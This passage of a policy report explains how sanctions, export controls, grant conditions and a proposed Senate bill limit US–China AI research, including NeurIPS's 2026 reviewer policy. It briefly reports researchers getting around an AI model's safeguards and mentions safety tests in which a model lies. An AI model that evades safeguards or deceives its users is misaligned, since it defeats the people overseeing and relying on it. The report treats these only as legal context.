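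On March 25, the China Computer Federation responded by asking Chinese computer scientists not to review for NeurIPS or submit papers to it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, which many Chinese universities use to judge academic work. The Guangming Daily article *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (詹, 2026) also reports that the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, stopped accepting applications for NeurIPS travel grants on March 27 and redirected the support to other conferences. CAST also refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers by researchers seeking support for its own projects.

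CAST accused the organizers of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). Some researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no ties to any listed institution, announced she would not review papers for the conference. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, told The Transmitter that the original policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

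NeurIPS (2026) apologized later on March 27, blaming a miscommunication with its lawyers and saying it had never intended to go beyond what the law required. It added that the corrected policy matched those of two other computer science publishers, ACM and IEEE, although IEEE had briefly restricted reviewers from Huawei in 2019 because of export controls.

Yicai Global (2026) also confused the lists, reporting that NeurIPS had excluded organizations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. NeurIPS's corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

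### Whether NeurIPS may review a paper from an SDN

NeurIPS's corrected policy still relies on the doubtful claim that US law "strictly" prohibits providing peer review, editing and publishing services to an SDN. OFAC reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2004 letter to IEEE. It approved ordinary peer review and copy editing for articles from a sanctioned country "or from an author with whom transactions are otherwise prohibited", a description that fits an SDN.

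The statute supports the same conclusion. The exemption for information limits the president's power under IEEPA as a whole, and Congress made no exception for anyone on a sanctions list. A finished manuscript by an SDN's employees is informational material, and a NeurIPS reviewer who criticizes it does much the same work as the IEEE reviewers whose procedures OFAC approved.

NeurIPS has some reason to be cautious. In its 2004 letter, OFAC answered a question about four embargoed countries and did not analyze SDNs separately. A few SDNs are also subject to other laws, such as the ban on material support for foreign terrorist organizations, which has no exemption for publications. Besides reviewing papers, NeurIPS also charges registration fees. If a blocked company paid one, NeurIPS would be receiving money from an SDN and selling it a service, which neither the 2004 letter nor the exemption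 clearly permits.

These concerns could justify refusing the fee or asking OFAC for a ruling, but not claiming that reviewing the paper is always illegal. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, suggested to The Transmitter that NeurIPS should say whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption. A specific license, or a letter confirming that the 2004 reasoning covers SDNs, would also settle the matter for other conferences.

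The policy also goes further than OFAC's rules require in its treatment of individuals. NeurIPS rejects submissions from anyone it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". It could therefore reject a paper that a professor at a blocked university wrote in a private capacity, even if the law allowed the submission.

### Chinese participation after the apology

The apology came more than five weeks before the submission deadline in early May, so Chinese authors who accepted it still had time to submit. The China Computer Federation does not seem to have carried out its threat. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议*, a web page based on the federation's recommendations, lists NeurIPS 2026 in the top rank, though the university may not have updated the page since March.

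Chinese institutions remained visible at NeurIPS, which lists organizers from Peking University and from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The conference also invited Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, to speak at its main venue in Sydney. *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase (网易), reports that he is the first scholar based at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to be invited to give a solo talk at the conference.

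Joint work with Americans also continued. One of the runners-up for the best-paper award has authors at the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the University of Southern California, according to 网易's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026). These examples show that the boycott was incomplete, but they come from the field's most successful researchers, who have the most to gain from attending. A doctoral student who relied on a CAST travel grant, or needed papers that would count toward a CAST project, had more reason to stay away.

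The episode also damaged trust. Chinese scientists worry that international venues could exclude them with little notice, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). In March 2026 the law had not changed, and the organizers corrected their mistake within a week. During a Taiwan crisis, sanctions might change every few days, and conference organizers would be even more likely to exclude people the law still allowed them to include.

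The table shows how the exemptions and licenses apply to common kinds of contact, assuming the work involves no controlled technology and Congress has not declared war.

| Contact | With a blocked Chinese institute, under a program without publishing or conference licenses | With an unlisted Chinese university, under an embargo with licenses like those for Iran |
|---|---|---|
| A talk | Unclear. A guest from the institute may probably speak at an American event if no money, benefits or training change hands; a lecture prepared for the institute may be a forbidden service | Licensed for Chinese participants at a public conference outside China; forbidden in China without a specific license |
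| A review of a finished paper | Probably exempt, on OFAC's reasoning in 2004, if the reviewer advises and does not rewrite | Exempt on the same condition |
| A joint paper | Forbidden, in OFAC's view | Licensed for the writing and editing; unclear for the experiments |
| A private briefing | Forbidden if it is custom advice; unclear if it is an informal discussion of published work | Forbidden if it is custom advice; unclear if it is an informal discussion of published work |
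| Custom code | Forbidden | Forbidden, because the publishing license excludes software development |

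## Export controls on technical knowledge

The Commerce Department already enforces export controls, which require neither a war nor a declared emergency. The controls cover knowledge as well as goods, so an American can violate them just by explaining a chip design to a Chinese colleague. But most open science falls outside the rules. Whether a project with a Chinese laboratory needs a license depends largely on whether the researchers are free to publish what they find.

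### Four questions, in order

A researcher in Berkeley who wants to send a file to Shanghai first needs to determine whether it is "subject to the EAR." Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover items in the United States, items of American origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American technology. They exclude published information, the results of fundamental research, and the content of ordinary university courses. If the file fits one of these exclusions, the researcher can send it without a license.

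If it does not, the researcher has to classify it. The Commerce Control List assigns codes to sensitive items. Code 3E001, for example, covers technology for developing or producing certain chips. Anything subject to the rules but absent from the list is "EAR99", the least restricted class.

Whether an export needs a license also depends on the destination and the recipient. Each code has reasons for control, such as national security, and a chart shows which destinations need a license for each reason. EAR99 information can usually be sent to China without a license, unless the recipient is on the Entity List or the sender knows it will help someone build missiles or chemical weapons.

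The last step is to check whether a license exception, a standing permission in the rules, covers the transfer. Few exceptions help with China. One lets American universities share controlled technology with their full-time foreign employees, but it excludes citizens of countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A researcher who finds no exception must apply for a license and wait for a decision.

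### When a conversation is an export

In these rules, technology is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*, which gives an older wording of the definition, lists blueprints, formulas, manuals and "technical assistance" such as training and consulting as forms it can take. Nobody needs an export license to tell a Chinese colleague about a laboratory's budget or to argue about AI policy, because that information is not technology.

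A person "releases" technology by letting a foreigner inspect something that reveals it, or by exchanging it in speech or writing. An engineer in California who shows controlled source code to a colleague in Shanghai on a video call has exported the code, even if the colleague saves nothing. *Deemed Export*, a guide from SLAC, the national laboratory at Stanford, gives the reading of plans and some hands-on training as examples of release. Giving someone a password also requires a license if the giver knows it will open controlled files that the person could not lawfully receive.

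When the release happens inside the United States, it is a deemed export to the foreigner's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A researcher born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. The rule does not apply to foreigners with US permanent residence or to protected people such as refugees, as the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* explains. Under TWEA, a Chinese student living in Boston would not normally be an enemy in a declared war, but under the deemed export rule a professor may need a license today to show controlled code to that student.

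Deemed exports cover technology and source code (the form of a program that people write and read), but not object code (the form that machines run). Storing an unclassified file on a foreign server with strong end-to-end encryption is not an export, as long as the file is not deliberately stored in China or another arms-embargoed country.

### Published information and fundamental research

Information is "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website or presenting it at a conference open to the interested public is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript that an author sends to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, provided the author intends to make it public if a journal accepts it.

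Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and on which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Its results are free of the EAR from the start if the researchers intend to publish them. The work still qualifies if no journal accepts it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Companies can use the exclusion too.

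A single contract clause can remove this protection. The exclusion does not apply while a sponsor may block publication or the researchers are bound by an agreement to keep the results secret. Sponsors may still check drafts for confidential information they supplied, and may briefly delay publication to protect a patent. A project can take government money and keep the exclusion, but if the grant bars foreign citizens from the project, the exclusion does not apply until the researchers have satisfied that condition and are free to publish. If a company decides partway through a study to keep the results to itself, they are subject to the EAR from then on.

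The exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs. If a chipmaker gives a Berkeley laboratory a confidential design manual, the laboratory may need a license to show it to a Chinese doctoral student, even if everyone plans to publish the resulting paper. The exclusion does not cover equipment, so the usual export rules apply to a server shipped to Shanghai for an open study.

### How the government could narrow the exclusions

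The policy behind the research exclusion dates from the Cold War. In 1982 the Defense Department had more than 100 papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego because it was alarmed by Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology. A National Academy of Sciences panel then concluded that universities accounted for very little of the technology leaking to the Soviet Union. In September 1985 Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, under which the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If the government needed to control federally funded research, it was to do so through classification. George W. Bush's administration confirmed the policy in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks.

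Any president can withdraw a presidential directive, because it is not a statute. The exclusions for published information and fundamental research are in Commerce regulations rather than the Export Control Reform Act, so Commerce can change them quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) relies on a provision of the Act that lets the agency issue final rules without first asking for public comment. The same provision bars most ordinary court challenges to export rules, though not constitutional ones.

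Commerce has already made exceptions to the exclusion for published information. Some published encryption software stays under the EAR, as do files posted online that a machine can use to make a gun. A similar exception could keep the weights of powerful AI models under export controls after their release. Commerce could also deny the research exclusion to any project with a partner in China.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined a release to include applying abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States", but Commerce dropped that wording in 2016. If that wording were restored, an American engineer who used controlled know-how while working in a Shanghai laboratory could be exporting that know-how even without showing anyone a document.

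### What controls model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide license requirements for advanced chips and created the first export-control code for model weights, 4E091. The code excluded open weights and covered only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a level that few if any had then reached. The rule extended to weights produced abroad on American chips and to fine-tuned versions of covered models.

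Companies never had to comply with the rule because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, before the main requirements took effect, that it would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so a researcher who looked up the law in August 2026 would have found a control on weights that the government was not enforcing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that code 4E091 was also removed. Neither the agency's summary of the new rule nor the law firm's list of its main changes mentions a replacement.

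As of December 2026, weights have no code of their own. Open weights that anyone may download and pass on count as published, so they are not subject to the EAR. Closed weights held in the United States are subject to the EAR, but most are probably EAR99. An American company could therefore usually send them to an unlisted Chinese university without a license, unless it knew of a forbidden use. Weights made for a controlled purpose, such as designing missile parts, might fall under a different code.

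This leaves a gap that matters more in a crisis than now, because few American companies want to give their best models to anyone. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A wartime rule could block new releases but could not recall weights already published.

### The order to Anthropic

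Commerce can also restrict individual models by writing to their owner. On June 12, 2026, it sent such a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The letter required a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could receive the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

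The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's statement, reproduced in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. It later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce withdrew the order on June 30.

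Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet is an export, since the user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the question unsettled, while Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal authority plausible. The Commerce Department had long held that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners run software on an American server without downloading it. That view favors Anthropic, but it would not cover an answer that contained controlled technology, such as instructions for making an advanced chip.

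No court ruled on the question before the order ended. In a war with China, Commerce could send similar letters to every large American AI company on the same day, and the companies would probably comply before contesting them, as Anthropic did.

### Training code and safety tests

The EAR applies to training code in the same way as to weights. Code in a public repository is outside the EAR. Code that a Berkeley–Shanghai team writes for an open study is also outside it, even before release, if the team intends to publish the code and has accepted no restrictions. A company's private training code is subject to the EAR, and whether it can go to China depends on its classification.

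Safety evaluations are harder to classify because researchers often test closed models under secrecy agreements. Suppose an American company lets a university team test an unreleased model for deception, on condition that the company can veto the paper. Because of the veto, the results are no longer fundamental research. They might still need no license, since nobody could learn how to build or run a product from a finding that the model lies in 4 percent of trials. The method used to make the model lie is closer to counting as technology.

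Tests of dangerous abilities carry more legal risk. The Commerce Control List covers technology for producing certain pathogens and for developing "intrusion software", a category of hacking tools. The rules on hacking tools exempt exchanges needed to report and fix a vulnerability. A joint team wanting to share unpublished results in either field would need a lawyer's opinion before its first technical call, and a written plan to publish would make that opinion much easier to give.

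### Remote use of advanced chips

Shanghai researchers who cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can sometimes rent time on chips located in another country. Commerce concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The November 2026 rule narrows this freedom. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to organizations headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles), or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centers that already supplied Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days from November 19 to get a license or face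 future restrictions. The recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

Few academic projects come near the threshold. A Shanghai team that rents 16 chips in Singapore to test a language model should not be affected, unless its share counts toward a larger total when the rule adds up what a data center provides to Chinese customers. An account on Berkeley's own cluster appears to be outside the new rule, because the rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and the chips stay in Berkeley. The account could still lead to an export if the Shanghai team used it to download controlled software.

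### Working with a partner on the Entity List

For a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List, the license requirement usually extends even to an EAR99 laptop, and most listings rule out the standard license exceptions. But a listing does not expand what the EAR covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security has confirmed that collaboration limited to fundamental research "cannot be subject to the Entity List's licensing requirements". An American can therefore write an open paper with a listed university, as long as they do not also provide controlled equipment, software or private know-how.

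In 2019, IEEE misjudged how export controls applied to peer review. The Commerce Department added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to the Entity List that May. Within two weeks, IEEE told its journal editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors, reasoning that unpublished manuscripts did not yet count as public. Chinese scientists protested, some resigned from IEEE's editorial boards, and the China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with one of IEEE's societies. IEEE lifted the restriction on June 2 after Commerce clarified the rules.

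IEEE could have found the answer in the regulations, which since 2016 had treated a manuscript as published when its author sent it to foreign reviewers intending to make it public. IEEE had lawyers and years of experience with sanctions but still misread the rule, which suggests that smaller organizations would do no better during a crisis.

The table assumes that no military or intelligence body is involved and that Commerce has sent no special letter.

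| What the American shares | With an unlisted Chinese university | With a university on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights or public code | No license | No license |
| Results of an open joint study | No license | No license |
| Closed weights | Usually no license | License under most listings |
| Private training code | Depends on its classification | License under most listings |
| An ordinary laptop | Usually no license | License under most listings |
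| An account on an American cluster | Probably no license if nothing controlled is downloaded | Probably no license if nothing subject to the EAR is downloaded |

### The suspended rule on affiliates

A listing currently covers only the organization that Commerce names, not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. In September 2025 Commerce issued the Affiliates Rule to extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organizations hold, directly or indirectly, a stake of 50 percent or more, much as OFAC does with blocked persons. Six weeks later, after a trade truce with China, Commerce suspended the rule for a year.

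The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but Commerce extended it to January 10, 2027. The rule is therefore not in force in December 2026, but it may return within weeks. If it does, an American who shares private code with a Chinese start-up will need to know who its shareholders are. Open research with the start-up would remain outside the EAR. The rule would change little for most public universities, since they have no owners in the usual sense.

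### Helping military and intelligence agencies

The controls described so far apply to items and information, but section 744.6 of the EAR applies to the activities of "U.S. persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States. They need a license to support certain activities anywhere in the world, including work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and work for military intelligence in China and some other countries. Support includes performing any service that the person knows may help such activities.

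The publication exclusion is a poor defense here because the rule restricts the help itself rather than the information. An American who spent a week teaching a Chinese military intelligence unit to use open-weight models could violate the rule without revealing anything unpublished.

The restriction does not cover every Chinese laboratory with an army contract, although a separate rule requires licenses for sending certain listed items to Chinese military users. In 2022 Congress gave Commerce authority to restrict American support for foreign military, security and intelligence services more generally. Commerce proposed such rules in 2024, but the regulations in force in August 2026 still referred only to "certain military-intelligence end uses and end users". Finalizing the proposed rules would be an obvious early step in a conflict over Taiwan.

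### United States v. Roth

The best-known prosecution of an American academic for sharing research was brought under the State Department's arms-export rules, not the EAR. John Reece Roth, an expert on plasma (electrically charged gas) at the University of Tennessee, worked with a local company on an Air Force project to develop plasma devices for steering drones. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to restricted data. In 2006 he also took project material on a lecture trip to China, although the university's export-control officer had warned him not to.

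A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defense articles and services without a license, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal, he argued that the government had to prove he knew the data were on the official list of munitions. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2011, holding that it was enough that he knew his conduct was unlawful. The officer's warning was strong evidence that he knew this.

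Roth's case shows that sharing data with one's own students in Tennessee can be a crime, but it is a poor guide to ordinary AI research because the work was for a weapon, under a contract with export restrictions. The arms-export rules also define fundamental research more narrowly, limiting it to accredited American universities, according to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*. A professor who brings a Chinese student into a restricted Pentagon project on drone software is in a position similar to Roth's, while one who studies language models with that student and publishes everything is not.

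### The dispute over tighter rules

Supporters of tighter controls argue that the exclusions are outdated. Few Soviet scientists worked in American laboratories when Reagan issued his directive, but Chinese researchers now work in many of them, and working together for months can teach skills that papers don't convey. When it announced its November rule, the Commerce Department warned that advanced AI could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation".

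The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. An annex covers the Chinese developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.

These findings support controls on model access, data sales and chips better than they support limits on joint papers. A rule against co-authorship would not slow distillation. The argument about skills is stronger, because a visiting researcher takes home more than the published results. But the rules already require a license when those skills amount to controlled technology and the work is not open research.

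Universities have opposed such proposals before. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended tightening the deemed-export rules, partly by considering a foreign researcher's country of birth as well as current citizenship. Commerce asked for comments in 2005 and received more than 300, many from universities. The universities objected that the change would require licenses for routine use of laboratory equipment, single out students by birthplace, and drive talented people to other countries, all to protect research that would be published anyway. They thought the government should classify truly dangerous work, as the 1985 directive provided.

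Commerce dropped the proposal in 2006. The universities had a strong case for open research in peacetime, when officials had a year to read the comments. In a war over Taiwan, Commerce could narrow the exclusions before hearing objections.

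## Grant conditions and proposed bans on joint AI research

Export controls allow a Berkeley professor to write an open paper with a colleague at Fudan University, but the terms of a federal grant may forbid it. A professor who breaks those terms can lose the grant and owe the government money, but risks prison only if they lie about the breach. A 2025 Senate bill would make most AI research with Chinese institutions an offense, regardless of who funds it.

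### The Wolf Amendment

The oldest of these conditions is a clause, named after Congressman Frank Wolf, that Congress has included in NASA's annual funding law since 2011. It bars NASA from using its money to work bilaterally with China or a Chinese-owned company, and NASA applies it to Chinese universities too. The clause does not cover multilateral projects, and NASA can make exceptions if it certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that an activity will not transfer sensitive technology or involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. NASA did this in 2023 so that its grantees could apply to study lunar soil that a Chinese probe had brought back.

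Officials have sometimes read the clause too broadly. In 2013 a NASA center in California barred Chinese citizens from a conference on distant planets, including some who worked at American universities. Wolf objected that his amendment did not restrict individuals unless they represented the Chinese government, and NASA reversed the decision.

NASA may be interpreting its rules more broadly again. It has told some grantees that papers they write with researchers in China may violate those rules, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026), *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration*.

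### The Pentagon's list and the university audits

The Pentagon's ban on funding joint fundamental research with institutions on its section 1286 list took effect in fiscal year 2026. Besides Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, the list includes several universities with large AI programs, such as the University of Science and Technology of China and Harbin Institute of Technology. Peking University and Zhejiang University are not on it. One entry covers the "Chinese Academy of Sciences and select affiliates" and names the academy's Institute of Computing Technology but not its Institute of Automation, another major AI laboratory. An American applicant would have to ask the Pentagon whether the Institute of Automation is covered by that entry.

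This restriction also bars using a listed organization's equipment, and the Pentagon now applies it to other lists. Its reviewers consult 13 federal lists, up from four in 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. One is the list of Chinese military companies, which includes Alibaba. It is unclear whether a Pentagon-funded laboratory that runs Alibaba's Qwen model is using Alibaba's "equipment". The word normally means physical apparatus, but a cautious university might choose another model.

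Northwestern University's *Department of Defense Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* warns that having published with a listed organization in the past five years may affect a researcher's eligibility or require mitigation. Under the Department of War (2026) matrix, co-authorship alone is not sufficient reason to refuse funding. A professor who wrote a paper with a Fudan colleague in 2023 may therefore have to explain it but should not lose a grant for that alone.

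In the summer of 2026 the Department of War ordered 30 universities to review their academic, financial and research ties with listed institutions and to report by August 31. Physics World named Harvard, MIT, Cornell and Johns Hopkins among them and noted that the Pentagon had not explained why it chose these universities. Universities that did not comply risked losing federal funding, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026).

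The funding ban applies only to research that the Pentagon pays for, but the order told universities to end "problematic partnerships" without limiting this to Pentagon projects. On October 19, the department announced that all 30 audited universities had resolved the ties it identified. An assistant secretary praised seven of them, including Penn State and Virginia Tech, for not "settling for minimum compliance", *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* reported. Such praise gives universities a reason to drop lawful projects as well.

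China's Ministry of Commerce responded on October 23 by accusing Washington of coercing American institutions into "taking sides" and promising unspecified "necessary steps" to protect Chinese institutions, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026). The list may grow further. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, had asked the Pentagon to expand it nine days earlier, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026).

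### The National Science Foundation's planned ban

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the academic computer science in the United States, so its rules affect more AI researchers than NASA's do. On July 8, 2026, NSF announced in its *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* that it would stop funding research collaborations with organizations on US restricted-party lists or their employees. The ban was not yet in force in early December.

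The plan's second part covers the "senior/key personnel" on a grant, usually the lead researchers and others named in the proposal. During the grant, they could not hold a position at a listed organization or accept research support from one, even for unrelated work. The ban on collaboration is narrower, covering only research the NSF award funds. A Berkeley professor with an NSF grant for robotics could still write a separate paper on language models with a Fudan colleague if neither NSF nor Fudan paid for her part.

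NSF is relying on 12 lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. They come from the departments of War, Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security, among others. The University of California, San Francisco, reminds its researchers that a funding agency can attach restrictions to a listing that the listing itself does not carry. On an NSF project, the ban would rule out even a joint paper with anyone at an organization on the Entity List or the list of Chinese military companies. It would therefore cover engineers at Alibaba and Baidu, as well as staff of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has hosted international meetings on AI safety and which Commerce added to the Entity List in 2025.

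NSF previously weighed the risks and benefits of each project and could let one proceed with safeguards. The new policy replaces this case-by-case approval with a full ban, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. Moolenaar called the policy "commendable and commonsense". It applies only to organizations on the lists, which do not include every leading university, although *Science* reported that it would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*.

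Applicants and their universities would have to certify compliance when they submit a proposal. The law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) warns that a false certification could bring liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties. Recklessness is enough, so a university that never checked its partners could be liable. NSF's letter does not define "collaboration", and Steptoe advises universities to examine joint papers, visiting scholars and shared data. A definition could be broad, since a draft House bill from May 2026 covers access to datasets or software and the joint supervision of students.

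NSF plans to introduce the ban with new grant guidance in fiscal year 2027, which runs to the end of September 2027. After receiving more than 3,000 comments, it published a revised draft in October. FASEB's *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), written for 21 scientific societies, welcomed that the revised ban depends on specific lists and that researchers may still attend international conferences with an open exchange of scientific information. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that other research groups still fear the rules will discourage useful partnerships. The restrictions may also apply sooner than the published timetable suggests, because the University of South Alabama's *Research Security* page says that NSF has already begun to apply them.

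### A proposed rule for every agency

On May 29, 2026, the White House budget office (OMB) proposed a similar condition for all federal grants and cited the Wolf Amendment as its model, China Daily reported. The proposal would prohibit using federal grants "for collaboration with, or activities in, a covered foreign country", according to Granted AI (2026), a vendor of grant services. It would also cover any entity that such a country owns or controls, presumably including Peking University and most other Chinese universities, even those not on a list.

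OMB planned to put the rule into effect on October 1, but the Senate then passed a stopgap spending measure that would prevent OMB from finalizing or enforcing it before December 11. NSF had drafted its guidance to match the proposal but removed the matching language from its October revision, according to FASEB. NSF intends to revisit the question once the government-wide rules are final, so the removal may be temporary (van Deelen 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). If OMB finalizes the rule, the exact contents of the 12 lists will matter much less to a federally funded researcher.

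Congress has considered restrictions that go beyond individual projects. The House version of the 2026 defense authorization act included the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal grants to researchers and institutions with broadly defined ties to "hostile foreign entities". Negotiators left it out of the final law, according to the American Institute of Physics.

### What S. 321 would forbid

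Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced S. 321 on January 29, 2025. Unlike a grant condition, the bill would apply to people who have never taken federal money. None of the 2026 funding measures goes as far. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) defines an "entity of concern" by category rather than by list. The term covers any university, research institution or company organized under Chinese law, along with the Chinese government, the Communist Party, the armed forces and their affiliates. The definition treats Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. It would cover a primary school in Chengdu and an American company's Chinese subsidiary.

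The research ban would apply to "United States persons", who include citizens, permanent residents, universities and companies. They could not intentionally conduct AI research or development in China. They also could not do so anywhere else with or for an entity of concern, or with a Chinese citizen who works for one. A second ban would cover transfers of "information relating to research" on AI, including transfers directly to or from China.

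The broad definition of AI covers any software or process that uses computation to help make decisions or collect data. It would include a weather model and might include a spreadsheet that sorts survey answers.

An individual who broke either ban would face a fine of up to $1 million, and an institution up to $100 million. Both would lose their federal grants and contracts and be ineligible for new federal aid for five years. The government could also sue for damages and a further fine. These bans carry no prison term, but the bill would add the offense to immigration law's list of "aggravated felonies", so a Chinese-born professor with a green card could be deported for writing a paper with a former classmate.

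A separate trade ban would take effect six months after enactment. It would prohibit anyone from importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, or exporting any to China. This would include copyrighted works and software that could contribute to AI capabilities. A willful violation would carry the same penalty as an export-control crime, up to 20 years in prison.

The bill contains no exception for fundamental research, published work, personal letters or safety. Its trade provisions mention licenses, so Commerce could perhaps permit some imports and exports, but its research provisions do not. The exemption for informational materials would not help, because it does not bind Congress. The research bans require only that a person act "intentionally", so a professor who sincerely believed that a joint paper was legal could still be guilty. Under IEEPA, that belief would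 normally be a defense to a criminal charge.

The table applies the bill's wording to acts that are normally lawful today and would become offenses without a war or an emergency.

| Act by an American researcher | Ban that would apply | Most severe penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a paper on AI safety with a colleague at Peking University | Research | $1 million fine and loss of federal grants |
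| Testing a model at an American company's Beijing laboratory | Research | $1 million fine and loss of federal grants |
| Answering questions about an experiment after a talk in Shanghai | Transfer of information | $1 million fine and loss of federal grants |
| E-mailing a published article on training methods to a colleague in Shanghai | Transfer of information; probably export | 20 years in prison if a willful export |
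| Downloading Qwen's weights from a server in China | Transfer of information; probably import | 20 years in prison if a willful import |

### The argument over the bill

Hawley introduced the bill days after the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model sent American technology shares down sharply. He argued in his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) that money and data flowing into Chinese AI "will ultimately be used against the United States". The office's summary mentions only American companies that do research in China or with Chinese companies, but the bill's text also covers every professor and university.

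Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, replied that the two countries' software is too entangled to separate. Engineers at Chinese organizations have contributed code to PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, and to NumPy, which researchers use for numerical work. An American company has no practical way to show that its next update contains nothing from China. Gupta and Reddie also feared that anyone who posted code publicly would count as exporting it once a Chinese laboratory downloaded it. Today's export rules exclude published code, but the bill does not repeat that exclusion.

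One study found that 19 percent of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while 10 percent of Chinese ones have an American co-author. The percentages differ because the same joint papers are divided by a smaller American total, so they do not support the study's inference that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse. The figures do show that a ban would remove a larger share of American output than of Chinese output, which is a problem for a bill meant to preserve an American lead.

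Gupta and Reddie also asked whether Chinese students could keep working in American laboratories. Under the bill's wording, a student who had cut all ties with institutions in China would not be an entity of concern or work for one. But many doctoral students are still finishing papers with their former universities in China. If a student was working on her former university's behalf, her American supervisor would be breaking the law by doing AI research with her.

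Their prediction that Congress was unlikely to pass the bill without major changes still looks right. But if a war broke out over Taiwan, members who wanted to respond quickly would already have a fully drafted bill.

### Investment and philanthropy

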